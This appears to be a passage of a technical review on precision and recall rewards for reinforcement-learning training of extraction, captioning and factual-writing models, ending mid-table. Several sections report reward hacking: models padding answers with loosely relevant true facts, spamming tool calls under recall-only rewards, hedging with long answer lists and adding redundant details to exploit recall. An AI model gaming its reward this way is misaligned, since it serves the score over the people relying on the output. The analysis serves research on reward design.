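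Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, met this problem when training a customer-support agent. The agent writes replies rather than JSON, and its references are replies that human operators sent to customers. The operators could see records that the agent couldn't. A checking program based on GPT-5.2 found full support for 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in the operators' replies. The checker was deliberately strict. In a test on 100 examples, it caught 90% of the claims that lacked full support, but only 66% of the claims it flagged were in that group. If these rates hold for the whole set, the true share of claims without full support is closer to 18% than 25%.

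They solved this by using a different standard for each measure. Precision compares the agent's claims with the evidence it retrieved for that reply, and recall counts only the operator claims that the checker had verified. To test the recall standard, they trained one agent with an F1 reward that counted all operator claims and another with one that counted only verified claims. A judge flagged hallucinations in 39.1% of the first agent's text answers and 32.5% of the second's. Both agents answered in text equally often, but the second addressed the customer's need slightly less often (68.3% against 72.6%), probably because some of the unsupported claims were what customers wanted to know.

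### Searching the document for a value

The cheapest source-based check looks for the exact text of each value in the document. *EAGER* (2026), for example, has a reward for extracted phrases that appear verbatim in the source. This catches most invented invoice numbers, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose an invoice contains these lines:

```
Invoice date: 12 February 2026    Due: 14 March 2026
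Subtotal: 1,233.77    VAT: 246.75    Total: 1,480.52
```

| Output | Correct? | Exact text in the invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Total: "1,480.52" | Yes | Yes |
| Due date: "2026-03-14" | Yes | No |
| Total: "1,233.77" | No | Yes |
| Due date: "2026-08-02" | No | No |

The check rejects the correct due date because the schema requires a different format from the one on the invoice. It accepts the subtotal in the "total" field because the number is on the page. Training with this check would reward a model for copying dates as they appear, but not for distinguishing a subtotal from a total.

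A better program converts dates and numbers to a common format before searching. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, also look for the value near an expected label such as "Total:" and check that the tax and total are consistent. A subtotal entered as the total should fail both tests, because it has a different label and leaves out the VAT. Their paper describes a commercial system and uses illustrative performance figures, so it doesn't show how many errors these checks catch. The checks also can't settle fields that require inference, such as a currency the model works out from the supplier's address.

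Another option is to make the model cite where it found each value. Zhang and colleagues count a field as grounded only if both the value and the citation are correct. The best system they tested reached an F1 of 84.9% when it had to identify the right page, but only 46.4% when it had to locate the exact words. A reward that required word-level citations would therefore reject many correct values, at least early in training.

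Misusing a real value is also harder to train away than inventing one. Stoianov and colleagues construct an example in which an agent retrieves the rule that a status updates within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. Their judge flagged 0.8% of the final agent's answers for bringing in outside facts, compared with 6.0% for an agent trained only by supervised fine-tuning. It flagged 8.0% and 10.2%, respectively, for distorting the retrieved evidence. The two agents differed in more than the precision check, but one would expect this contrast from a reward that detects missing support more easily than misused support.

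### A claim-based reward for clinical notes

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The output is prose in four sections (what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the assessment and the plan), not JSON. The reward works as follows:

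1. Before training, GPT-4o extracts a list of short factual claims from each conversation. These are the reference claims.
2. The model being trained writes three notes for a conversation, and GPT-4o splits each note into claims.
3. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports.
4. Recall is the share of the reference claims that the note supports.
5. The reward is ten times the F1 score.

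$$r = 10 \times \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One version adds a gate that sets the reward to 0 if F1 is below 0.6. A note with no unsupported claims must then cover at least 43% of the reference claims to get any reward, so a very short, safe note gets none. The gate also gives poor and terrible notes the same reward, so if all three notes for a conversation score below 0.6, the model learns nothing from that conversation. This was probably uncommon, since the untrained model already averaged 0.73.

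The paper is inconsistent about precision. Its formula checks each claim against the conversation, but its training algorithm computes precision against the reference claims. Under the algorithm's version, a note would lose points for a true statement that GPT-4o had left out of the reference claims.

The table turns the published precision and recall into error rates. The second test set, ACI-Bench, played no part in training.

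| Test set and model | Note's claims without support (%) | Reference claims missing from the note (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training: before GRPO | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| After GRPO | 10.1 | 30.8 |
| After GRPO with the gate | 10.1 | 31.1 |
| ACI-Bench: before GRPO | 11.4 | 34.8 |
| After GRPO | 9.2 | 30.4 |
| After GRPO with the gate | 10.4 | 30.4 |

On notes like those in training, unsupported claims fell by about a third and missing claims by about an eighth, so the model wasn't simply writing more or less. The gate mainly sped up training, letting the model reach similar scores after two passes through the data instead of three.

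These scores come from the same evaluation method as the reward, which may make the trained model look better than it is. Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the two models' notes on ACI-Bench. It found fewer hallucinations and omissions after training, with omissions falling most in the patient-report and plan sections, but showed almost no preference between the models on factuality. The paper shows these results only as charts.

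### MeasHalu

*MeasHalu* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used separate rewards for different kinds of error in extracting measurements from scientific papers. From a sentence about samples annealed at "up to 798 °C", the model should extract the quantity and unit, then link them to the thing measured (the samples) and the property (temperature). Some measurements also have a qualifier, such as a condition under which they hold. The output is structured text, though not JSON.

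Training has two phases, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. In the quantity phase, the reward adds a format term to three others:

$$r_{\text{scope}} = -\lambda_1 N_{\text{scope}} + \beta P_{\text{ans}}$$

$$r_{\text{fab}} = -\lambda_2 N_{\text{unparsed}}$$

$$r_{\text{mis}} = F1_{\text{tok}} - \lambda_3 (1 - P_{\text{tok}})$$

$P_{\text{ans}}$ is the precision of the extracted answers. $N_{\text{scope}}$ counts strings that contain a number but aren't measurements, such as "Fig. 1", and $N_{\text{unparsed}}$ counts strings that software can't interpret as a quantity. The last term compares individual tokens with the reference and penalizes answers that include too much surrounding text. The λs and β are weights.

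Huang and colleagues define fabrication to include values that are absent from the source, but the published formula for $r_{\text{fab}}$ doesn't check the source. An invented "70 m" parses and avoids this penalty. The two precision terms can still lower the reward for it, because they depend on the reference.

The relation phase replaces the scope and fabrication penalties with bonuses for completeness. For each predicted group $p$ and the reference group $g$ that it matches, the model earns

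$$\lambda_{\text{step}}\,|p \cap g| + \beta_{\text{full}}\,[g \subseteq p]$$

The first part of the formula above rewards each correct component, and the second adds a bonus for recovering the whole group. A further term gives extra weight to the components that are hardest for models. Wrong extra components don't reduce either part, so the reward relies on its other terms to discourage them, including a token-level penalty like the one in the quantity phase.

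The paper doesn't count errors by type before and after training, so the best evidence comes from removing parts of the reward. In the quantity phase, GRPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.539 to 0.812. The score was 0.735 without the out-of-scope term and 0.779 without the fabrication penalty. Both terms helped, but the out-of-scope term includes $P_{\text{ans}}$, so its larger effect may not come from filtering out figure labels.

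For the 7-billion-parameter model, the relation phase improved the links between quantities and what they describe:

| Component | F1 without GRPO | F1 with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.846 | 0.848 |
| Unit | 0.863 | 0.860 |
| Thing measured | 0.429 | 0.455 |
| Property measured | 0.397 | 0.442 |
| Qualifier | 0.155 | 0.170 |
| All components | 0.479 | 0.512 |

In the annealing example, the model linked 798 °C to the furnace before GRPO and to the samples afterwards. A verbatim check would have accepted either answer because both words appear in the sentence.

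The completeness bonuses didn't get the model to find more of the rarest components, such as qualifiers, though they were designed to. Under a more lenient matching rule, recall on these components fell slightly, from 0.259 to 0.246, while precision rose from 0.325 to 0.436 because the model gave fewer wrong answers.

### Model judges and string checks

A language model judge can recognize that "14 March 2026" and "2026-03-14" are the same date, or that a subtotal isn't a total, but when it is part of a training reward it has to assess every output. Stoianov and colleagues ran 40 training steps with 256 prompts each and 8 outputs per prompt, so GPT-5.5 had up to about 82,000 outputs to judge. String checks on the same number of outputs would cost almost nothing.

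Judges also make mistakes. On 1,025 support answers, the judge that Stoianov and colleagues used for evaluation had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.74 in detecting answers that at least one human reviewer had marked as wrong. In 70 of the disagreements, reviewers had flagged currency symbols that their own software had corrupted, and in 40 the judge had correctly noticed missing information that reviewers overlooked. But the judge also missed 103 substantive errors.

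When the judge misses errors, the penalty for wrong values becomes weaker. Suppose a correct value is meant to score 1, a blank 0 and a wrong value −3, so the model should fill a field only when it is at least 75% sure. If the judge catches 74% of wrong values and accepts the rest as correct, a wrong value scores −1.96 on average, and the threshold drops to 66%. A developer could raise the penalty to compensate, but that wouldn't help if the judge consistently misses the same kind of error. The model could then learn to make that error more often.

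The share of answers flagged also depends on the judge. GPT-5.5 flagged 13.6% of answers from the fine-tuned agent and 8.6% from the final one, while Kimi K3 flagged 4.5% and 1.5% of the same answers. All four judges that Stoianov and colleagues tried ranked the two agents in the same order. A reward with fixed penalties is more sensitive to the choice of judge than this ranking is, because a lenient judge applies the penalties less often.

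Judging prose adds another source of error, because the judge first has to split the text into claims. *VeriFact* (2025) found that an existing method extracted incomplete facts 12.68% of the time, often because they had lost a condition, and missed an average of 1.24 facts per response. A JSON record mostly avoids this step, since its fields are already separate.

String checks also make errors. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *Beyond Exact Match*, compared 6,400 extracted product attributes with reference values. Of the 3,172 that failed an exact match, 737 (23.2%) passed a fuzzy one. They inspected 50 of these and judged all of them correct, including "100% cotton" where the reference had "Cotton". But their fuzzy rule gives full marks if the output is part of the reference value, so on an invoice it would accept a total of 480.52 when the reference value is 1480.52.

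On factual questions, a judge can recover many of the correct answers that exact matching rejects. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that its judge had much higher recall than exact matching, with very high precision. In one sample of 135 answers the judge had accepted, people confirmed that 129 were correct.

For invoices, a program can check totals, dates and tax numbers after converting their formats, and use nearby labels to catch values in the wrong field. A judge then only has to check supplier names, item descriptions, inferred values and anything the program can't find in the text. The ReceiptBench reward already divides the work in a similar way when it compares values with the reference record.

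## Separate rewards for grounding, restraint and coverage in event extraction

Checking for exact text works best when every correct answer is a phrase from the source, as in event extraction. For each event in a passage, a model copies out the trigger (the word that signals the event) and the arguments (the people, places and things involved), and gives each argument a role. *EAGER*, a September 2026 paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. Besides the reward for verbatim phrases mentioned earlier, it uses rewards for restraint, coverage and exact boundaries. It adds each of these separately to an F1 reward and reports how the error counts change.

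The model receives the event types as Python classes and returns its answer as Python objects, which work much like JSON records. One type covers arrests and has three roles. Suppose the text is "Police arrested two protesters in Moscow on Friday after a march near the ministry." The correct output is:

```
Justice_arrestJail(
    mention="arrested",
    Agent=["Police"],
    Person=["two protesters"],
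    Place=["Moscow"])
```

A role corresponds to a field, and an argument to the field's value. The model can leave a role empty if nothing in the text fits it.

### The baseline and the four additions

The baseline reward has two parts. The first is 1 if the output parses and 0 otherwise, and the second combines six F1 scores, two for triggers and four for arguments. The researchers had already combined several rewards in *Aligning Instruction-Tuned LLMs for Event Extraction with Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, including one for how similar the output's wording was to the source, but the new rewards are more specific.

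**Groundedness** is the average of the share of the output's triggers that appear verbatim in the text and the share of its arguments that do. An output with no events gets 0.

**Over-generation** compares the size of the output with the size of the reference:

$$R_{\text{ovr}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{E^+ + A^+}{n^* + a^*}\right)$$

Here $n^*$ and $a^*$ are the numbers of events and arguments in the reference, and $E^+$ and $A^+$ are the amounts by which the output's counts exceed them.

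**Coverage** makes the opposite comparison. With $n$ events and $a$ arguments in the output, it is

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{n}{n^*}\right) + \min\left(1, \frac{a}{a^*}\right)\right]$$

**Span precision** gives partial credit for arguments with slightly wrong boundaries. It pairs each argument $\hat{a}$ with the most similar reference argument $a^*$ for that role and divides the number of words they share by the number of words in either. If the output contains the whole reference phrase plus extra words, the score is

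$$\max\left(0,\ \text{overlap} - \frac{|\hat{a}| - |a^*|}{|a^*|}\right)$$

where the bars denote length in words. "The two protesters" has an overlap of 2/3 with "two protesters" and loses 1/2 for the extra word, which leaves 0.17. The reward averages these scores.

The paper also sets the span reward to 0 when "no overprediction occurs". Taken literally, this rule would give a span reward of 0 to an output with three exact arguments, and adding "the" to one of them would raise the reward to 0.72. The added word would lower the F1 scores, which require exact boundaries. The code may not work as the paper describes.

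### Right number, wrong arguments

Over-generation and coverage both compare counts. Neither checks whether the arguments are correct, even though the paper describes coverage as a form of recall. Suppose the model writes four outputs for the arrest sentence, all with the right trigger and event type:

- Output 1 gives only the person, "two protesters".
- Output 2 fills all three roles wrongly, with "ministry" as the agent, "march" as the person and "Friday" as the place.
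- Output 3 has all three correct arguments, but adds "ministry" as a second agent and "Friday" as a second place.
- Output 4 has the correct agent and person, but gives the place as "Red Square", which isn't in the text.

| | Groundedness | Over-generation | Coverage | Average F1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
| Output 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
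| Output 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Output 4 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The last column follows the paper's method, which puts the rewards on a common scale within the group before adding them. The format and span rewards don't distinguish these outputs. Output 2 gets full marks on all three new rewards despite having no correct arguments. Its combined score is slightly higher than that of Output 4, which has two correct arguments, and much higher than that of Output 1, which has one correct argument and no wrong ones. The totals depend on which outputs are in the group, but the weakness comes from the reward formulas. A coverage reward that counted only matching arguments would have given Output 2 half marks, for its event alone.

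The formulas also don't work for texts with no events. Over-generation and coverage would divide by zero, and groundedness would be 0 for a correct empty output but 1 for an invented event made of words from the text. Such texts are common in M2E2, a news dataset the researchers used, which has 6,013 texts but only 1,105 events. The researchers describe building each training prompt around an event type that occurs in the text, so they may have left texts with no events out of training. That would have avoided the problem but given the model little practice at returning nothing.

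### What F1 already penalizes

The paper justifies the over-generation reward by stating that F1 "does not explicitly penalize spurious predictions". F1 has no separate term for them, but it penalizes them through precision, although that penalty is small when the score is already low.

The arrest sentence has three arguments. Adding a fourth, false one lowers argument F1 from 1.00 to 0.86 if the first three are correct, and from 0.33 to 0.29 if only one of them is. The over-generation reward falls by 0.25 in both cases, so it discourages surplus arguments even when the rest of the output is mostly wrong. But it has no effect until the output has more arguments than the reference, so a model that has found one of the three could add two false ones without lowering this reward.

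### Results of adding each reward

The researchers trained GoLLIE-7B, a model built for information extraction, on seven English datasets together, covering news, drug side effects, cybersecurity and molecular biology. The table shows the average F1 on all seven, the score on M2E2, and the average of the other six (calculated from the published scores).

| Reward | All seven | M2E2 | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
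| Baseline | 27.36 | 30.22 | 26.9 |
| Baseline + groundedness | 28.73 | 36.72 | 27.4 |
| Baseline + over-generation | 28.78 | 39.20 | 27.0 |
| Baseline + coverage | 28.45 | 31.52 | 27.9 |
| Baseline + span precision | 28.99 | 34.26 | 28.1 |
| All rewards | 30.79 | 46.09 | 28.2 |

Each addition raised the average, and all four together raised it most. But about two-thirds of the overall gain comes from M2E2. On the other six datasets, the full set of rewards is barely better than span precision alone, and the over-generation reward makes almost no difference.

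The baseline also did unusually badly on M2E2, scoring 30.22, which is lower than the 32.14 that GoLLIE-7B got before any of this training. Another run with the same two rewards scored 43.46 there. That run didn't vary the event types shown in the prompt, although varying them helped on every other dataset. So some of the apparent benefit of the new rewards on M2E2 may just reflect a poor baseline run. Without the varied event types, adding all four rewards lowered the seven-dataset average from 23.56 to 22.54.

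The scores for the four single additions span about half a point, which is too little to rank them, since the paper's scores for the full method vary by more. Its appendix gives 41.33 on M2E2 instead of 46.09, and its seven scores average 30.04 instead of 30.79.

Arguments improved more than triggers. Averaging the detailed scores gives a gain of 4.1 points for arguments and 2.0 for triggers when all the rewards are used. (The paper's summary gives 7.4 and 2.1, but the larger figure doesn't match its detailed results.)

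### Fewer extra arguments, more missing ones

The error counts show that F1 rose mostly because the model made fewer wrong additions rather than fewer omissions. The table gives the range of changes from the baseline across the other five runs.

| Type of error | Change from baseline |
|---|---|
| Extra arguments | −2,086 to −3,917 |
| Extra roles | −1,988 to −3,600 |
| Right text in the wrong role | −1,693 to −2,534 |
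| Hallucinations | −152 to −196 |
| Missing arguments | +430 to +2,422 |
| Missing roles | +222 to +1,080 |

The groundedness reward increased missing arguments the most, by 2,422. All the rewards together increased them by 956. According to the paper, this was a smaller increase than with any single reward aimed at precision, so the smallest increase, 430, probably belongs to the coverage reward. The over-generation reward reduced total errors the most, by 8,315, followed by the full set of rewards, which reduced them by 6,639. These totals count some mistakes more than once, since an argument in a role that should be empty can count as both an extra argument and an extra role.

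The trade-off between extra and missing arguments was much better with all the rewards than with groundedness alone. Whichever run each end of the range belongs to, the full set removed between 2.2 and 4.1 extra arguments for every additional one it missed, while groundedness alone removed between 0.9 and 1.6. If a missing argument does much more harm than an extra one, the groundedness run might be worse than the baseline.

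The researchers count a trigger or argument as a hallucination only if it doesn't appear verbatim in the text. Many of the extra arguments would also be hallucinated fields in the sense used so far. If a text doesn't name who made an arrest and the model writes "ministry" as the agent, the word appears in the text, but the text doesn't say the ministry made the arrest. Changes in extra arguments were more than ten times as large as changes in hallucinations, so the model's main problem was putting text from the document where it didn't belong, which a verbatim check can't detect.

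The groundedness reward wasn't clearly better than the others at reducing hallucinations. They fell by 152 to 196 in every run, including those whose added reward didn't use the source. Extra arguments also fell by at least 2,086, even with the coverage reward, which doesn't penalize them. On PHEE, the dataset about drug side effects, the F1 for arguments with the correct role rose from 46.2 to between 57.1 and 60.3 with each added reward. Since four different rewards had such similar effects, part of the cause is probably something they share. The baseline run may have been unusually poor, or any additional reward may help by separating outputs that the baseline scores equally.

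Missing arguments rose with the coverage reward, which is also odd. The model may already have written too many arguments, in which case coverage would usually be at its maximum and provide no training signal. The definition of the error could also explain the rise. An argument counts as missing only if the model has found its event, so a model that finds more events has more chances to miss arguments.

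Every run either added a reward or used all of them, but none varied their relative weights. The results therefore don't show whether halving the weight on groundedness would have kept most of the benefit with fewer omissions. The researchers write that balancing precision and recall remains difficult. A verbatim check also suits their datasets better than it would suit invoices.

### Does a low F1 explain the extra arguments?

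Under F1, an entry is worth including if its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. The baseline's average is 27%, so the threshold is about 14%, and an argument with a one in seven chance of being right would still be worth adding. Lipton and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a classifier can't tell positive items from negative ones, it maximizes its expected F1 by labelling everything positive. So it would make sense for a weak model trained on F1 to write too many arguments, as the baseline did. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't measure how likely the model's guesses were to be right.

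An older experiment fits the same explanation. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of End-to-end Event Extraction*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained a model on Chinese financial documents, first by imitation and then with F1 as the reward. The model decides whether to include each candidate for each role. Imitation would normally lead it to include candidates that are more than 50% likely, whereas maximizing F1, at a score of about 77%, favors including those above 39%. After the switch to the F1 reward, precision fell from 83.8% to 79.9% and recall rose from 70.6% to 75.7%, as expected from the lower threshold.

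They also tried a stricter reward that counts a whole event as false if any argument is wrong, but only reduces the credit in proportion for missing arguments. Suppose an event has three roles and the model is certain of two. Leaving the third blank earns two-thirds of the credit for a correct event. Filling it earns full credit if the guess is right and none if it is wrong, so the guess must be right more than two-thirds of the time to be worth making, even before counting the penalty for a false event. Compared with imitation, training on this reward raised precision from 60.4% to 66.2% and recall from 52.4% to 56.7%, both measured by the strict rule. This is another way to make a model more careful without changing beta, although it penalizes an event as heavily for one wrong argument as for three.

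The low threshold can't fully explain the baseline model's extra arguments in *EAGER*. If they had been worth including under F1, removing them should have lowered the score, but average F1 rose in every run where they became less common. At least some of them must have been less likely to be right than the threshold requires, so the baseline model was guessing more than its own reward justified.

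The individual datasets give mixed evidence. The over-generation reward lowered F1 on CASIE, Genia2013 and MLEE, where the baseline scored between 16 and 24 and guesses that are unlikely to be correct should still help. It raised F1 on PHEE, where the baseline scored 54, but also by nearly three points on WikiEvents, where the baseline scored only 20.

### Two other composite rewards

The rewards in *EAGER* have no weights set by hand. Sun, Ma and Yu (2026), in *STAR-OPD*, do give grounding a chosen weight. Their model reads product reviews and extracts sets of four items: the target, the aspect, the opinion and the sentiment. If a review complains that a bag's zipper got stuck, the target is the zipper and the aspect is hardware quality. One of the comparison models wrote "handle" instead, a word that wasn't in the review. The hallucination term is

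$$R_{\text{hall}} = 1 - \frac{\text{sets with a target that is not in the review}}{\text{all sets in the output}}$$

This reward has a weight of 0.25, or 0.30 for reviews that probably discuss a part of a product, where invented targets are more common. An empty output gets 0, because otherwise a model could avoid the penalty by extracting nothing. A model can still earn the full reward by extracting a single set with a real target, however many others it leaves out.

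The reward also does little to discourage surplus sets. Its two main correctness terms score only the sets that the program has paired with the reference, so an extra set with a real target goes unpenalized. If the output already contains an invented target, the extra set even improves the hallucination term by lowering the proportion of invented targets. The restraint probably comes from the other half of the training, in which the model learns to match a larger teacher model on its own outputs.

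The full method reduced the rate of invented targets to 7.22%, compared with 9.75% for a model of the same size that only imitated the teacher's answers and 6.67% for the teacher itself. Removing only the hallucination term lowered F1 from 0.747 to 0.737, so the term helped overall, but this result doesn't show whether it made the model miss more.

Sun and colleagues report that moving the weights by 0.05 made little difference. Weighting four of the terms equally lowered F1 to 0.734, but this version also dropped the format term, and removing that term alone gave 0.735. So there is no clear evidence that the particular weights mattered.

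Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond path selection*, reward the evidence as well as the answer. Their method, R²GRPO, extracts the tasks, methods and datasets named in scientific papers and the relations between them. The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- the F1 score
- the word overlap between extracted names and the reference
- whether the evidence that the model quotes appears in the source, with a deduction for long quotations
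- whether its reasoning follows certain patterns, such as explaining what leads to what

The deduction stops a model from quoting the entire sentence every time. But a model can still pair a short, genuine quotation with a wrong relation, and the pattern term rewards the form of the reasoning, so the model could earn both rewards without extracting anything correctly.

Compared with GRPO on F1 alone, the four-part reward raised F1 from 48.84 to 54.59 for relations and from 76.18 to 77.55 for names. One would expect quoted evidence to help more with relations, since a relation depends on what the sentence states about two names. But Li and colleagues changed several reward terms at once, and their prompt also told the model to quote its evidence and explain the relation, which could have helped even without a reward.

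## Experiments that reward one side or vary the balance

*EAGER*'s event-extraction experiments added new rewards to F1 but never changed the weights. Runs that differ only in how much precision and recall count would show the effect of the balance more directly. Researchers have run similar experiments on other tasks, either rewarding only precision or only recall, or repeating a run with a different weight. None of these tasks involves filling in a JSON record from a document.

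### Recall alone

The closest is calling chemistry tools. The model answers a question by calling programs that look up or compute values, and each call is a JSON object with the tool's name and its named arguments. The output therefore resembles a list of small records. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, scored these calls against a reference list, which averages 3.15 calls per question. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO for 100 steps, without supervised fine-tuning first, so that nothing but the reward would shape its behavior. In both runs shown here, a reference call earned credit only if the model matched its tool and its arguments:

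| Reward | Calls per question | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Attempts with no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 85.1 | 86.2 | – |
| Recall alone | 18.33 | 19.7 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| F1 | 3.06 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

(Precision and recall in the table compare only the names of the tools.)

Rewarding recall alone raised recall by 8 points and lowered precision by 75 compared with rewarding F1. With the recall reward, about half the calls repeated a tool the model had already used, and almost every attempt used up its call budget before the model answered. This is expected when the inclusion threshold is zero. Two other versions of F1 also kept the number of calls within 0.1 of the reference average.

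The F1 reward was better at removing extra calls than at adding missing ones. Llama-3.1-8B started out making far too many calls, and training on F1 raised its precision from 36.7% to 95.3%. Qwen3-4B started out missing many calls, and the same training raised its recall only from 73.8% to 77.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference calls raised it to 93.5%. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce calls that the model already makes in some of its samples, so an extraction model that consistently omits a field may need more examples of that field rather than a higher weight on recall.

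Rewarding recall alone also did damage in free text, which is much less structured than a JSON record. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions, each with a list of rubrics that state what a good answer should contain. The usual reward is the weighted share of rubrics that the answer satisfies, which is a form of recall. Training on it raised recall from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5% and the average length rose from 2,432 to 9,195. If those lengths are in characters, many answers probably came close to the 2,000-token limit, which may have stopped them from growing further. In one published example, the model explains that allergies can cause coughing, signs off, and then repeatedly starts answering again. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 3.1% of comparisons.

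Ryu and colleagues also tried to fix this without adding a precision term. In one attempt, they added two rubrics to every question, requiring the answer to be factually correct and to contain nothing unnecessary. In another, they gave more weight to the rubrics for what an answer should leave out. Precision stayed low, at 27.6% and 24.2% respectively. About 90% of the rubrics in the dataset require something to be present, so adding two rubrics or giving more weight to the others did little to offset them.

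### Precision alone

In theory, a model rewarded only for precision should output the one item it is surest of. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found something different when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long factual answers. A program splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. With F supported claims out of T, the full reward is

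$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer to the same question. The table shows averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer over the untrained model's.

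| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision alone | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision + relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

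Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, including 10.9 from an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own most precise answers. The answers contained more supported claims than before, but GPT-4o judged them worse, and Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

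This works because adding a claim raises the precision score, F/(T + 1), whenever the claim's chance of being right exceeds the current score. A model with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.65, so adding any claim it is more than 65% sure of will help. General facts about immigration law easily meet that threshold, and a model can always add more of them. The theoretical result about outputting a single item assumes that the remaining items are less certain than the first, which is true of the fields on an invoice but not of everything a model could write about the law.

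The relevance term stopped most of this padding and raised the win rate to 54.4%, while precision fell by 1.6 points. The detail term seems too weak to explain a gain of eight claims and nearly five points of precision. At a λ of 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, and the training method didn't enlarge that difference by rescaling rewards within a group. Some of the gain could be chance variation between runs.

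Gao, Dong and colleagues tested precision and recall rewards separately on video captions, using the same weighted sum of the two as in the earlier derivations.

 In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they split each caption into claims. Precision depends on how many of the claims the video supports, with only half credit for true claims that a reference caption leaves out. Recall is roughly the share of the reference caption's claims that the model's caption includes. The full reward puts 70% of the weight on precision. On DREAM-1K, a captioning benchmark, the three versions scored as follows:

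| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Recall alone | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| 70% precision, 30% recall | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

The precision-only reward produced higher precision than the recall-only reward, and the recall-only reward produced higher recall, but the gaps are small compared with those in the chemistry experiment. The mixed reward also produced higher precision than the precision-only reward, which the weights can't explain. The benchmark scores a caption against a written description, whereas the precision reward gives some credit for any true detail. Adding recall steers the model towards the events that people and reference captions tend to mention, which could raise its precision on the benchmark.

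Gao and colleagues count each supported claim that isn't in the reference as half a claim in both the numerator and the denominator of recall. A caption that matches 6 of 10 reference claims and adds 4 other true ones has a recall of (6 + 2) / (10 + 2), or 0.67. With 40 other true claims, its recall would be (6 + 20) / (10 + 20), or 0.87, although it would still miss the same 4 reference claims. They therefore cap the extra claims that count at the number of reference claims missed, here 4. They report that without the cap, the model could exploit recall by adding correct but redundant details.

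### Changing the weight

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2Search*, varied a weight directly. Their model, A²Search, looks up answers to questions that may have more than one valid answer. Its output works like a single list field whose length the model has to decide. If the output has the right format, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if no answer is right} \\ 1 - w(1 - F_1) & \text{if at least one is right} \end{cases}$$

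Here w is a penalty weight. (The paper calls it alpha, but it is different from the precision weight α used so far.) With w at 0.8, the 7-billion-parameter model gave about one answer per question throughout training. At 0.2, its lists quickly grew longer. At 0.4, the value Zhang and colleagues kept, the number of answers settled at a moderate level. The paper shows these results only as curves.

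The penalty weight w doesn't change the balance between precision and recall in the usual sense. Suppose the model's first answer is certainly right and it could add a second. Adding the second answer raises F1 from 2/3 to 1 if it is also valid, and lowers F1 from 1 to 2/3 if it isn't. The reward rises or falls by w/3, so the second answer is worth adding if it is more than 50% likely to be valid, whatever the value of w.

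What w does change is the value of hedging when the model might have nothing right. Take a question with one valid answer, and compare a single guess with a list of ten answers that is certain to contain the right one:

| Penalty weight | Reward for the list of ten | A single guess is better if at least this sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 82% |

A single correct answer earns 1 in every row. At 0.2, the nine wrong answers lower the reward so little that the model should hedge unless it is very confident.

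Zhang and colleagues also attribute the short outputs at 0.8 to the training data. Only 19% of their 49,938 questions had more than one valid answer, so a second answer was usually wrong. In Omni-Persona, too, the mix of questions had a clearer effect than the sizes of the rewards and penalties.

Some hedging seems to have survived at 0.4. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step research questions, the 7-billion-parameter model gave more than one answer to 47% of questions, while the paper estimates that about 20% have valid alternatives. It gave more than three answers to 6.9% of questions. The average across all questions was 2.26 answers, which implies that these longest lists averaged about eleven. The 20% estimate may be too low because it comes from a limited number of samples, but lists of eleven answers look more like hedging than thoroughness.

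Ryu and colleagues compared several ways of combining the same two measures on their medical questions. They count a sentence towards precision only if it is correct and necessary. To judge necessity, they divide one credit per rubric among the sentences that address it, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. A sentence needs enough total credit to count as necessary.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
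|---|---|---|---|
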